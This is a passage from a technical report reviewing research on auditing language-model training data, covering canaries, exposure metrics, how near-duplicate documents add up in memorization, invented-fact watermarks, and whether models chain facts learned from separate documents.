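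Six more models of 1 billion weights were trained on the inserted texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the final model did not memorize them. When they fell in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Given the reversals that Schwarzschild and colleagues found in fine-tuning, a developer should check this advice against the planned learning rate before relying on it.

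Wei and colleagues also checked for interference by training three models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the test questions. Each behaved like the model trained with all three. This is compatible with the OpenAI results because the two checks cover different things. The training data for the privacy-only model still contained biographies at every dose, so a biography that appeared once shared the run with others that appeared 256 times. The check therefore shows that books barely affect biographies, but not whether biographies affect each other.

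The biographies also show that recall depends heavily on the prompt. Each biography lists nine details, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. When prompted with the preceding part of the biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after sixteen copies. Accuracy was much lower when Wei and colleagues gave only the person's name. It also varied by type of detail, so a model can learn one fact from a document and miss another. Two-hop questions tend to supply little more than a name, so a model may fail them even when it could supply the same details from a fuller prompt.

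The chats come closer to the subject of this report. Each appears under a random username and implies a persona that the model has to infer. Asked to pick a user's persona from ten options, the models did little better than chance. Asked to pick the username for a given persona, they reached 34% at best, for chats that appeared 64 times. Success would not establish that a model had combined documents, because one chat can be enough to infer the persona.

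### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 1.8% of the data in a shared pretraining run with material for ten experiments. One experiment planted canaries, while others added mathematics problems, leaked benchmark answers into the training data or tried to make the model reveal its prompt. They compared the resulting model with an existing one that had nearly the same training but none of the experiments. On 10,000 benchmark questions that were not part of the experiments, the new model scored 55.15% and the existing one scored 55.51%.

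For this to work, each experiment's outcome must have the same distribution no matter which others are present. Checking every combination would take more runs than the method saves. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took a partly trained model and trained it for a few more steps, with about 1% of the data coming from a single experiment. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a grid, and any large value off its diagonal means one experiment affects another.

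To confirm that the test could detect interference, they first applied it to ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects of this kind among the planned experiments. The test suited every experiment except the one on verbatim memorization. It covers pairs of experiments and the full set, so it could miss more complicated interactions. Because the canaries counted as a single experiment, it also cannot detect canaries influencing each other, the effect Schwarzschild and colleagues observed.

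The canary experiment added random tokens, rare tokens or tokens to which a model assigned low probability to the ends of conversations, which appeared 1, 4 or 16 times. Rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by low-probability tokens and then random ones. An earlier study found the same order in fine-tuning. Increasing the number of copies from 1 to 16 doubled the measured risk for rare tokens. Conversations without a canary gave no detectable signal when they appeared only once.

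When a canary appeared only once in the training data, a Gaussian watermark worked even better than a rare token. The watermark adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the network, and the auditor later checks whether the trained model responds to that noise. Only someone who controls the training process can plant this kind of canary.

Another of the ten experiments suggests a way to handle the uncertainty about dose. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about invented subjects from an existing dataset and had a language model reword each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured how well the model being trained had learned the facts, then inserted more or fewer of the reworded texts to keep that measure close to a target. The final model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. An auditor could adapt this method so that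 a model learns two facts about equally well before being tested on combining them, though the experiment did not try that.

### Strange text and natural text

Auditors also have to decide how odd a canary should look. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* compares several kinds on the archive of Enron emails, using Google's Gemma 3 model. The simplest are strings of 60 random tokens. Another kind is a pair of tokens repeated thirty times, where each token occurs once in the data but the two never appear side by side. The paper also tests real Enron emails that the researchers held back, and short introductions made by filling a template with random personal details.

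The last kind of canary comes from a language model asked to write an internal email for an American energy company around the year 2000. The researchers varied the model's temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely as it is raised. At 0.8, the emails read like normal office correspondence, and one reports a delayed propane delivery to Midland. At 2, an email may begin normally and then turn into fragments of several languages.

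The best canary design depended on the test. Emails generated at high temperatures were the easiest to recognize as training data. The model was best at completing a canary from its opening when the canary was generated at a temperature of 0.8 to 1.5. Random tokens did poorly with fewer than 30 copies, so a stranger canary is not always easier to memorize.

The training method explains part of this. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. With the smallest set tested, a 1-billion-weight model best memorized emails generated at temperatures of 0.8 and 1, which were close to what it would normally write. With larger sets, it best memorized emails generated at higher temperatures. When the researchers trained the entire network, even random tokens became almost perfectly recognizable after ten copies. An auditor who plants random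 strings in a LoRA run could get a low reading because the added weights have too little capacity for random text, even though they can still store a customer's email.

### Identifiers already in the data

All these methods need access to the data before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using random strings that other people have already published. Code repositories and discussion sites contain many of them, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and hashes, which are fixed-length codes that software computes from files. The rules for generating these strings are public, so an auditor can produce as many alternatives as needed.

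For each real identifier, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives of the same type. If the model never saw the real identifiers, their ranks among the 128 candidates should be spread evenly from first to last. A clear departure from this is evidence that the model trained on the data. With 128 candidates, the exposure of each identifier can be at most 7 bits.

Most identifiers give a weak signal on their own. For Pythia 12B, an open model, the simplest test had an AUC of 0.72 on identifiers from the GitHub code in its training data and 0.51 on GitHub code held back from training. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the test was no better than guessing, even for training data. Combining several such tests over 100 identifiers was much more reliable. Across three Pythia models and one OLMo model, this method detected every portion of the training data tested and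 gave no false positives on held-out data.

The alternatives must have exactly the same format as the real strings. If the real hashes use lowercase letters and the generated ones use capitals, the model may rank the real ones higher for that reason alone, and the test will give a false positive for a model that was never trained on them. Auditors also cannot choose how often or when an existing identifier appears. People normally publish hashes in full, so ranking a hash tests whether the model retained a stated string. It offers no obvious way to test whether the model has drawn a conclusion that follows only from two documents together.

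### Do conspicuous canaries measure the right thing?

Researchers disagree about whether a canary should be as easy to memorize as possible or resemble the records it represents. The strongest argument for easily memorized canaries comes from differential privacy, whose guarantee covers every record, however unusual. A single record that leaks more than the guarantee allows is enough to refute it, even if typical emails leak little on average.

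*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* shows that an audit can miss leakage if its canaries are weak. The researchers trained a model with a very small amount of privacy noise and planted each canary once. They treated leakage as a concern if a test could recognize 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of those not planted. Only emails written by a language model met this threshold, so an auditor who used genuine Enron emails, templates or random tokens would have found no cause for concern.

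The objection is that such results are weak evidence about anyone's actual data. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that their measurements do not directly calibrate the risk for natural private records. They think a random code might reasonably stand in for a social security number, but that it is a bigger leap to assume models memorize abstract facts about a person in the same way. The differences between types of personal detail in Hubble support their caution. The Google researchers, who favor unusual canaries, also accept that canaries more like the private data may better reassure people that data like theirs is safe.

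A conspicuous canary is well suited to trying to break a formal guarantee, but not to estimating how often ordinary records leak. Even the first use assumes that conspicuous text is the worst case, and results with random tokens show that it may not be. A low reading from a conspicuous canary therefore does not set an upper limit on the risk to normal text, although a high reading does prove that the model can leak.

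Natural-looking canaries seem the better starting point for testing whether models combine information from separate documents, though no published experiment has compared them with random-token canaries for this purpose. The model has to use the planted facts as well as retain them. It may well be able to connect a woman to her employer and the employer to a city, but a string of sixty random tokens contains very little that it could link to anything else.

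## How near-copies in separate documents add up

Canary experiments have already measured surface pooling, a form of cross-document integration in which near-copies of a passage strengthen a model's memory of it. This work began with a problem with copyright traps. Writers who suspect that AI developers train on their work can hide an invented passage, or trap, in it and later test whether a new model gives that passage an unusually high probability. A trap may need as many as 1,000 repetitions to be detectable, but developers routinely delete repeated text from their training data, a step called deduplication, which would delete the traps too.

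In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted each 100-token trap along with nine fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some tokens replaced. When they planted ten identical copies instead, a membership test had an AUC of 0.90 (guessing gives 0.5). With four tokens replaced in each fuzzy duplicate, the AUC was still 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy, so the altered copies helped the model memorize the original.

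### What a near-copy is worth

An AUC depends on the model, the learning rate and the passage, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.87 doesn't show how much each altered copy contributed. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) therefore measure that contribution as an equivalent number of exact copies.

The researchers used a language model to write 200 canaries of 100 tokens each, then planted half and withheld half. They inserted each planted canary and nine fuzzy duplicates of it at random positions in a public-domain book. For training, they split the books into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, about 43 per book, so the model being trained processed most of the ten versions separately even though they came from the same book. After one pass through the books, they tested how well that model's probabilities separated the planted canaries from the withheld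 ones.

For comparison, they trained more models on one, two and so on up to ten identical copies of each canary. This gave them a curve of AUC against exact copies. For any set of fuzzy duplicates, they could find the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUC, which they call ν_eq. One of the ten versions is always an exact copy, so they subtract it before working out the value of each fuzzy duplicate:

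> ρ = (ν_eq − 1) / (n_dup − 1)

Here n_dup is the total number of versions, and ρ is the exact duplicate equivalent. In one run with the open model GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers replaced ten tokens in each fuzzy duplicate. The ten versions together had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ = 5.36/9, or 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65. Two such near-copies therefore add more to the model's memory of a passage than one more exact copy.

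The same model gave these averages for other changes:

| Change to each fuzzy duplicate | Value in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.90 |
| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| 75 tokens replaced | 0.08 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
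| 1 random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract gives a value of up to 0.8, about what five replaced tokens produce. Four models from different developers gave similar results, between 0.60 and 0.65 with ten tokens replaced and between 0.13 and 0.19 with fifty. Changing the learning rate or the membership test made little difference. However, all these models have fewer than three billion weights, which is small by current standards.

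The insertion results need a baseline because a model can learn a 20-token piece without learning what comes before or after it. Shilov and colleagues therefore scattered the pieces independently through the training data, and each scattered set was worth 0.48 of an exact copy. So more than half of the 0.83 in the table could come from learning the pieces in isolation, and only the remainder suggests that the model connected them across the inserted token. The gap was smaller for shuffled text. When they shuffled 10-token pieces until half of all token pairs had changed order, each near-copy was worth 0.44, compared with 0.31 for scattered pieces.

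A high value of ρ also doesn't mean the model can recite the passage. Even after ten exact copies, when the AUC was 0.96, GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete only four of 100 canaries exactly when given their first halves. Near-copies did bring its continuations closer to the original. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1, the continuations averaged 0.06 after a single copy, 0.11 with nine near-copies that each had ten tokens replaced, and 0.18 with ten exact copies.

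### Wording or meaning?

A near-copy usually shares both words and meaning with the original, so either could explain the effect. To separate them, Shilov and colleagues chose replacement words in two ways. In one version, they picked from the ten words that another language model ranked as most plausible in that position. In the other, they picked at random from its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which often turned the sentence into nonsense. With ten tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 for plausible words and 0.54 for random ones. Replacing five more tokens with plausible words lowered ρ slightly more, from 0.65 to 0.52.

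Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change much more of the wording, contributed less. Even the best ones, at 0.34, contributed less than copies garbled by 15 random tokens, at 0.43. Among the three sets of paraphrases, those that shared more wording with the original contributed more. Canaries that were close to gibberish to begin with gave much the same results as coherent ones. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the effect is mainly syntactic, by which they mean that it depends much more on specific overlapping tokens than on shared meaning.

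One comparison in their data points the other way. The GPT-4o paraphrases shared less wording with the originals than copies with 25 random replacements did, whether one counts single tokens or runs of two or four. Yet the paraphrases were worth more, at 0.34 against 0.29. Shared meaning could explain this. So could averaging, since the paraphrases varied widely and a few nearly unchanged ones may have produced most of the effect. The researchers accept that meaning may play some role, and that the balance could differ in larger models trained from scratch. A more capable model might respond similarly to two documents with the same meaning, even if they share few words.

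Another limitation is that the experiment measures only whether a paraphrase makes the *original wording* more probable. A model could learn everything a paraphrase says about Ilse Varga's door code without the original sentence becoming more probable. How much a model pools wording is therefore not evidence of whether it pools meaning.

### Why deduplication leaves near-copies behind

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-identical documents, which made up about half of the original text. They took 100 passages that each still appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the collection for similar ones. From this sample, they estimated that an average passage had, besides its exact copies, about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within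 50, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. If each of the 4,000 closest counted as 0.6 of an exact copy, the low end of the researchers' range, together they would equal 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 or so actual ones.

The researchers chose heavily repeated passages, so these numbers do not describe ordinary text. But more than 700,000 passages in the collection appear at least 1,000 times. Many near-copies come from templates. For example, Wikipedia's articles on French communes often differ only in the name and a few details, and software licenses are reprinted with small formatting changes.

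Deduplication misses these passages for two reasons. Methods that compare whole documents miss a passage shared by two otherwise different pages. Methods that compare passages usually delete only exact matches of 50 tokens or more, so a few well-placed changes prevent deletion. In SlimPajama, this kind of filter would leave the average passage with about 2,500 near-copies that differ from it by 20 edits or fewer. Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens would catch more of them but would also remove useful text from many documents.

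Fuzzy copyright traps exploit this weakness. In their 2024 experiments, Shilov and colleagues found that the longest match between versions of a trap averaged 61 tokens with four replacements at random positions. Spacing the replacements evenly reduced the average to 41, below the usual threshold, while the AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. They also warn that near-copies can distort studies of memorization that count only exact repetitions in real data.

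### Completing text that was not in the training data

In the mosaic memory experiments, the model always saw at least one intact copy of the canary. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the model sees none.

The researchers pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for about 152,000 passages. They deleted those passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the test.

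The result depended on what they counted as the same text. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models still completed up to 40% of them word for word. The strictest filter deleted any 50-token stretch that shared even one 5-gram (a run of five consecutive tokens) with one of the passages. About 1% of the completions remained after this filter, but it also removed about 31% of the training data.

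Many of the passages that survived exact deletion were boilerplate, such as plant catalog entries and citations from a study-guide website. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a random sample of the survivors, and found near-copies of every passage in the sample. After the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals, and the researchers found none that required anything more creative. Deleting a text and retraining can therefore fail to stop a model from producing it, even though this is often treated as the ideal way to make a model forget.

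Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse: making a model complete a text by fine-tuning it only on altered versions. Their main targets were three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 versions of each target, using three methods:

- **Changing capitals.** An example in Liu's talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025) begins "in His OlYmPIC DEbut". A person can still read it easily, but the model receives different tokens. This generally worked, if the test ignored capitalization.
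- **Leaving gaps.** Random tokens replaced part of the text, at different positions in each version. Even with half the tokens replaced, the smallest model tested, with 0.5 billion weights, could complete the original word for word.
- **Stitching pieces.** Each version kept one continuous piece of the text in its original position and filled the rest with random tokens. The pieces overlapped, so in principle the model could join them. With 25-token pieces the models mostly failed, and with 100-token pieces only some succeeded. Increasing the overlap made little difference.

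The stitching test is the closest of the three to combining separate documents, and it worked least well. Part of the reason may be that each 25-token piece contains only a tenth of the text, so the model sees any given token less often than in the version with gaps. But a 100-token piece contains about 40%, not far from the 50% that worked so well with gaps. A more likely explanation is that every version with gaps spans the whole text, so a single document can show the model how the beginning relates to the end. With pieces, the model has to work out the order from the overlaps. (Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.)

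The experiments measured different things, which is why this result seems to conflict with the finding that scattered 20-token pieces were worth 0.48 of an exact copy. Scattered pieces can make a passage's words more probable when an auditor supplies the full text, but to generate the passage on its own, the model must also have learned the order of the pieces.

### Watermarks made of invented facts

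Another way to mark a dataset is to keep a fact constant and vary the wording. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented a dish called Heritage Pie. To choose its four attributes, they had a language model list 50 plausible options for each and drew one at random from each list. The resulting pie came from Argentina and contained pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about it.

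After training, the researchers compared the model's loss (its average cost per token) on the true description with its loss on 1,000 descriptions that used other attributes:

> z = (loss on the true description − mean loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

A z-score below about −1.7 would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough to bring the z-score below this threshold. Cui and colleagues then continued training OLMo-7B, an open model, on 1,000 documents about the pie mixed with 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The z-score was −5.4. After further training on trivia questions, it was −4.6, and the model named the correct attribute in 76.5% of its answers to questions about the pie.

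The design is close to a canary test because the attributes are random and the alternatives are known. Four lists of 50 distinct options allow 6.25 million combinations, so exposure could reach 22.6 bits if the true combination were ranked among all of them. Ranking it among only 1,000 alternatives would cap exposure at about 10 bits. Cui and colleagues report only z-scores and accuracy, so this conversion to exposure is an adaptation.

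Varying the wording weakened the watermark when there were few documents, but the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. It also protected the watermark from deduplication. In a test with 25 documents, the longest phrase they shared was "The Heritage Pie is a". The model therefore learned the facts from documents with little shared wording, and a test of exact wording could easily have missed this. However, Cui and colleagues used hundreds of documents, while the mosaic experiments used ten versions of each canary, so the two results do not show how much more efficiently models pool facts than wording.

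The pie test also doesn't show that a model can combine different facts. The prompt for each document included the target attributes, so a single document could state the pie's country, meat, vegetable and fruit. To answer a question about the country, the model only has to recall a repeated fact in a new form, whereas it must combine two facts to work out where Ilse Varga's employer is based.

### What a rise in exposure can show

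The method for valuing near-copies should also work with exposure instead of AUC, though this too is an adaptation. In the earlier banking task, four exact copies gave a median exposure of 3.95 bits and eight gave 8.90. If a set of near-copies gave 6.4 bits in the same task, it would be equivalent to about six exact copies. The conversion fails near the maximum exposure, which the model reached at sixteen copies, because adding more copies would not change the result.

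If adding near-copies raised a canary's exposure, and an otherwise identical run without them showed no rise, this would be good evidence that text in separate documents had strengthened the same memory, provided there were enough canaries to rule out chance. It would not show that the model had inferred the secret, because the intact canary already contains it. Leaving out the intact copy would make the test harder, but the near-copies might still contain the full secret.

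Even a secret that no document contains in full can have high exposure without any reasoning by the model. Suppose one document reveals that Varga's four-digit code begins with 44, and another that it ends with 71. If the model has learned each half separately and gives each a probability of 50%, the complete code has a probability of 25%. It easily ranks first among the 10,000 possibilities, for the maximum exposure of 13.29 bits. The model has used both documents, but the halves are combined only because the score adds up the model's loss on each token. High exposure would therefore not show whether the model can use one fact to look up another.

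Near-copies also make it harder to judge the dose of each fact in a test of combination. Suppose an auditor states one of the facts in an original sentence and nine paraphrases, each in its own document. The values Shilov and colleagues measured imply that those ten documents would strengthen the model's memorization of the original wording only as much as two to four exact copies would. The model might still have learned the fact well, as happened with Heritage Pie. Asking the model about each fact directly would therefore be a better check than counting documents or measuring the exposure of one sentence.

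## Chaining two facts learned from separate documents

Two-hop questions, such as where Ilse Varga's employer is based, test whether a model can chain facts from separate documents. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with invented people. The models often answered correctly when they wrote out their reasoning first, but did no better than chance when they answered immediately. In later experiments, models have answered immediately with accuracy well above chance, mostly when they had learned at least one of the two facts before the experiment.

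### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 sets of linked facts, each naming a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, the fine-tuning data covered each fact separately and also included two-hop questions of the form "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Some answers gave the city immediately and others spelled out the reasoning first, so the model had many examples of chaining the two facts. For the remaining 243 sets, the data contained only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Templates produced 30 wordings of every question and answer, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

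The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", but their accuracy fell to chance when they couldn't.

Accuracy can miss a weak preference for the right answer, so for the two open models the researchers also compared each model's loss on the correct cities with its loss after they had shuffled the cities among the questions. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so on average the models showed no preference for the right city. An auditor who ranked all the cities and calculated exposure would probably also have found a chance-level score, though this is an extrapolation from the losses.

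The same models used both facts correctly in writing, so this failure did not come from never learning one of them. However, when Balesni and colleagues removed the training examples with written reasoning, Llama 3 8B still recalled the individual facts but became much worse at combining them in writing. An auditor who plants only plain statements could therefore underestimate what a model can do with written reasoning, at least for a model of that size and age.

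The researchers tried two repairs, the first of which addressed the order in which a network can look up facts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). To answer the question about Russ in a single pass, the model has to retrieve Hay in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model has already passed that layer by the time it retrieves Hay. The researchers therefore trained only the early layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, but accuracy remained at chance. The wrong order could hardly have been the whole problem, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time.

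The second repair was a training penalty that pushed the model to represent the spouse internally while it processed a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

### Facts that meet in one document or prompt

The accuracy of immediate answers rose above chance when the researchers put both facts about a couple in the same training document. They always put the marriage before the birthplace, because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Separating the two facts with a few sentences about the couple's heights and shared love of climbing made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance.

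Even with ten other couples in between, the loss on the correct answers stayed better than chance, so the model had learned something that its accuracy did not show. Exposure should also be able to detect such an effect, but this would be a new use of the metric.

A model that succeeds when both facts appear in one document may not be chaining them. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ and Showing appear together, the model can learn to predict one directly from the other. An auditor testing for chaining therefore has to keep the two facts out of the same training sequence as well as the same document. Developers may join short documents to fill a sequence, which could bring the facts together by accident.

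The other way to bring the facts together is to put them in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered above chance when the prompt listed the facts about one couple among those about ten others. Larger models are much better at this. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, all three models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When they had to recall real facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, although they had learned every fact involved. At four or more hops, accuracy from memory was 12% or lower. So these models can chain facts, but do it much less reliably when the facts are in their weights.

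Smaller models may struggle to combine facts even when all of them are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 or 2 trillion tokens each. The prompt contained three people's birth years and, for each of three more people, the name of someone in the first group born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The task takes about 100 tokens, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the requested year directly.

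These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This and their smaller size may partly explain why they did worse than the models in *ImplicitHop*. A useful preliminary check for an auditor is to test the model with both facts in the prompt. A model that fails this check is a poor indicator of whether separate training documents can be combined, because it cannot reliably combine facts even when it doesn't have to remember them.

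### One fact the model already knew

Balesni and colleagues also tested pairs in which only the first fact was invented. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created her favorite programming language, that relied on a second fact the model could have learned in pretraining. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. When it answered immediately, it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right.

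Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since a model can name a plausible programmer without knowing anyone's favorite language. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the test with 18 sets and also tested the model before it saw any of the invented facts. It answered 8% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 17% after. The gain from the invented facts was about nine percentage points, which is much smaller than the headline figure suggests but still evidence of chaining. In the original test, the loss was also clearly lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones.

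Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form that a model cannot reason with, the model should have failed whenever the first fact was invented, even when the second fact was real. Differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and use of paraphrases did not explain why models could combine one kind of pair but not the other.

They hypothesized that a model learns to use the bridge entity differently from each fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Written reasoning turns the output into an input by adding the name to the text. To answer immediately, the model must use its internal output directly as an input, and its training may not have made the two compatible. Both later explanations develop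 this idea but differ on what the model is missing.

### Practice with combined facts

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues looked for the cause in pretraining. They invented 100,000 people, each with six details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They then trained small models from scratch on five differently worded biographies of each person.

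For one group of people, the researchers added text that combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. People in the other group appeared only in biographies. Their friends and enemies came from the same group, so none of them ever served as the bridge in a combined statement.

Some of the added text named the bridge and some left it out. It was either ordinary prose or triples, a structured notation that lists a subject, a relation and an object. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group. They tested it on the other quarter and on the second group:

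| Added text in pretraining | First group, two-hop accuracy | Second group, single-fact accuracy | Second group, two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Prose that names the bridge | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Prose that leaves it out | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Triples that name the bridge | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Triples that leave it out | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds, as prose and triples | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

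Forgetting cannot explain the result for the second group, because in the last row the model answered 83% of the questions about single facts for these people but only 1% of the two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see someone in combined text during pretraining before it can chain facts about that person without written reasoning.

The 0.83 for the first group is harder to interpret because the combined text in pretraining had covered the people in the test, although they were new to the fine-tuning stage. Some of the answers may have been in that text, in which case the model only had to recall them, which would not count as cross-document integration. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a general method of chaining.

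The experiment also cannot show which of the two facts needs the practice, because neither had been practiced for people in the second group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts linking 2,000 abstract entities, along with 273,600 two-hop examples. All the single facts were in the training data, but the two-hop examples used only 95% of them, so the model knew the other 5% but had never practiced combining them with other facts.

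The model eventually answered every new question that combined two practiced facts. Later in training, it also began to answer questions whose first fact was unpracticed, but it stayed near chance when the *second* fact was unpracticed, however long training continued.

The researchers attribute this to differences in what the model's layers learn. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers must then look up a fact about it. If that fact appeared only on its own in training, the upper layers have not been trained to look it up.

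To check this explanation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues continued training only the upper layers on the unpracticed facts. This training included no two-hop questions and supplied each fact in the internal form that the lower layers produce. The model then did much better on the questions it had been failing. They then built a looped model, which runs the same layers twice so that the same layers look up both facts. Its accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was unpracticed and 84% when both were. With language data based on real facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

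This offers a possible explanation for the half-invented pairs. The fact that someone's favorite language is Scala was new to Llama, but Scala's creator was not. The model had probably met facts about Scala in many settings during pretraining, including text that combined them with other facts. The first fact can be new, in this account, as long as the model has practice in using the second. (The connection is an inference, since nobody can easily check what Llama's pretraining text combined.)

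Many controlled experiments train a model to predict only the final answer of each example, whereas language models normally learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports results for both methods. With either one, a standard transformer and two looped models correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop example. But they also answered fewer than a third of the questions whose bridge had appeared, so they had barely learned to chain facts.

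One likely reason the looped models failed here, after looping had succeeded earlier, is that they had less practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues supplied about seven two-hop examples for each practiced fact, while Zhang and Chen mainly used two. Zhang and Chen cite other work in which looped models succeeded with about seven or more. It is unknown how much practice ordinary web text provides.

Zhang and Chen then designed models that feed the bridge back into the network as if it were an input word. When trained to predict only the final answers, one of these models correctly answered almost every question that involved an unpracticed bridge. When it was trained to predict every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and fell to 49% by the end of training. Throughout the decline, the model still answered the single-fact questions perfectly and nearly always identified the right bridge,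 but it failed when looking up the second fact.

A model can therefore lose the ability to chain facts without forgetting the facts. If this also happens in ordinary language models, an auditor who tests only the final model could miss an ability the model had earlier in training. The evidence so far comes from tiny models with an unusual design and a single sentence format.

### How fine-tuning stores the bridge

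Shi argues that models already know how to chain facts, but that fine-tuning stores new facts in a form the next step in the chain cannot use. The evidence comes mainly from knowledge editing, in which researchers train a model to replace one fact with another. In one example, the model learns that Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. It can then repeat this fact, but when asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, it answers "Latvia" instead of "Latvian".

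The main test uses 213 questions like this one, where the first fact is new and the model probably already knew the second. Before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% of the corresponding questions based on the original facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, it answered 30%.

Shi located the problem with a technique called patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity during a run. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. For the Latvia example, the patching experiment works as follows:

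1. Give the original model the sentence "This is about Latvia" and record its hidden state at the last token of "Latvia" in one of the middle layers.
2. Give the fine-tuned model the two-hop question, and stop at the same layer.
3. Find the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". Replace the hidden state there with the one recorded in the first step.
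4. Let the model finish the run, without changing its weights or anything else, and check its answer.

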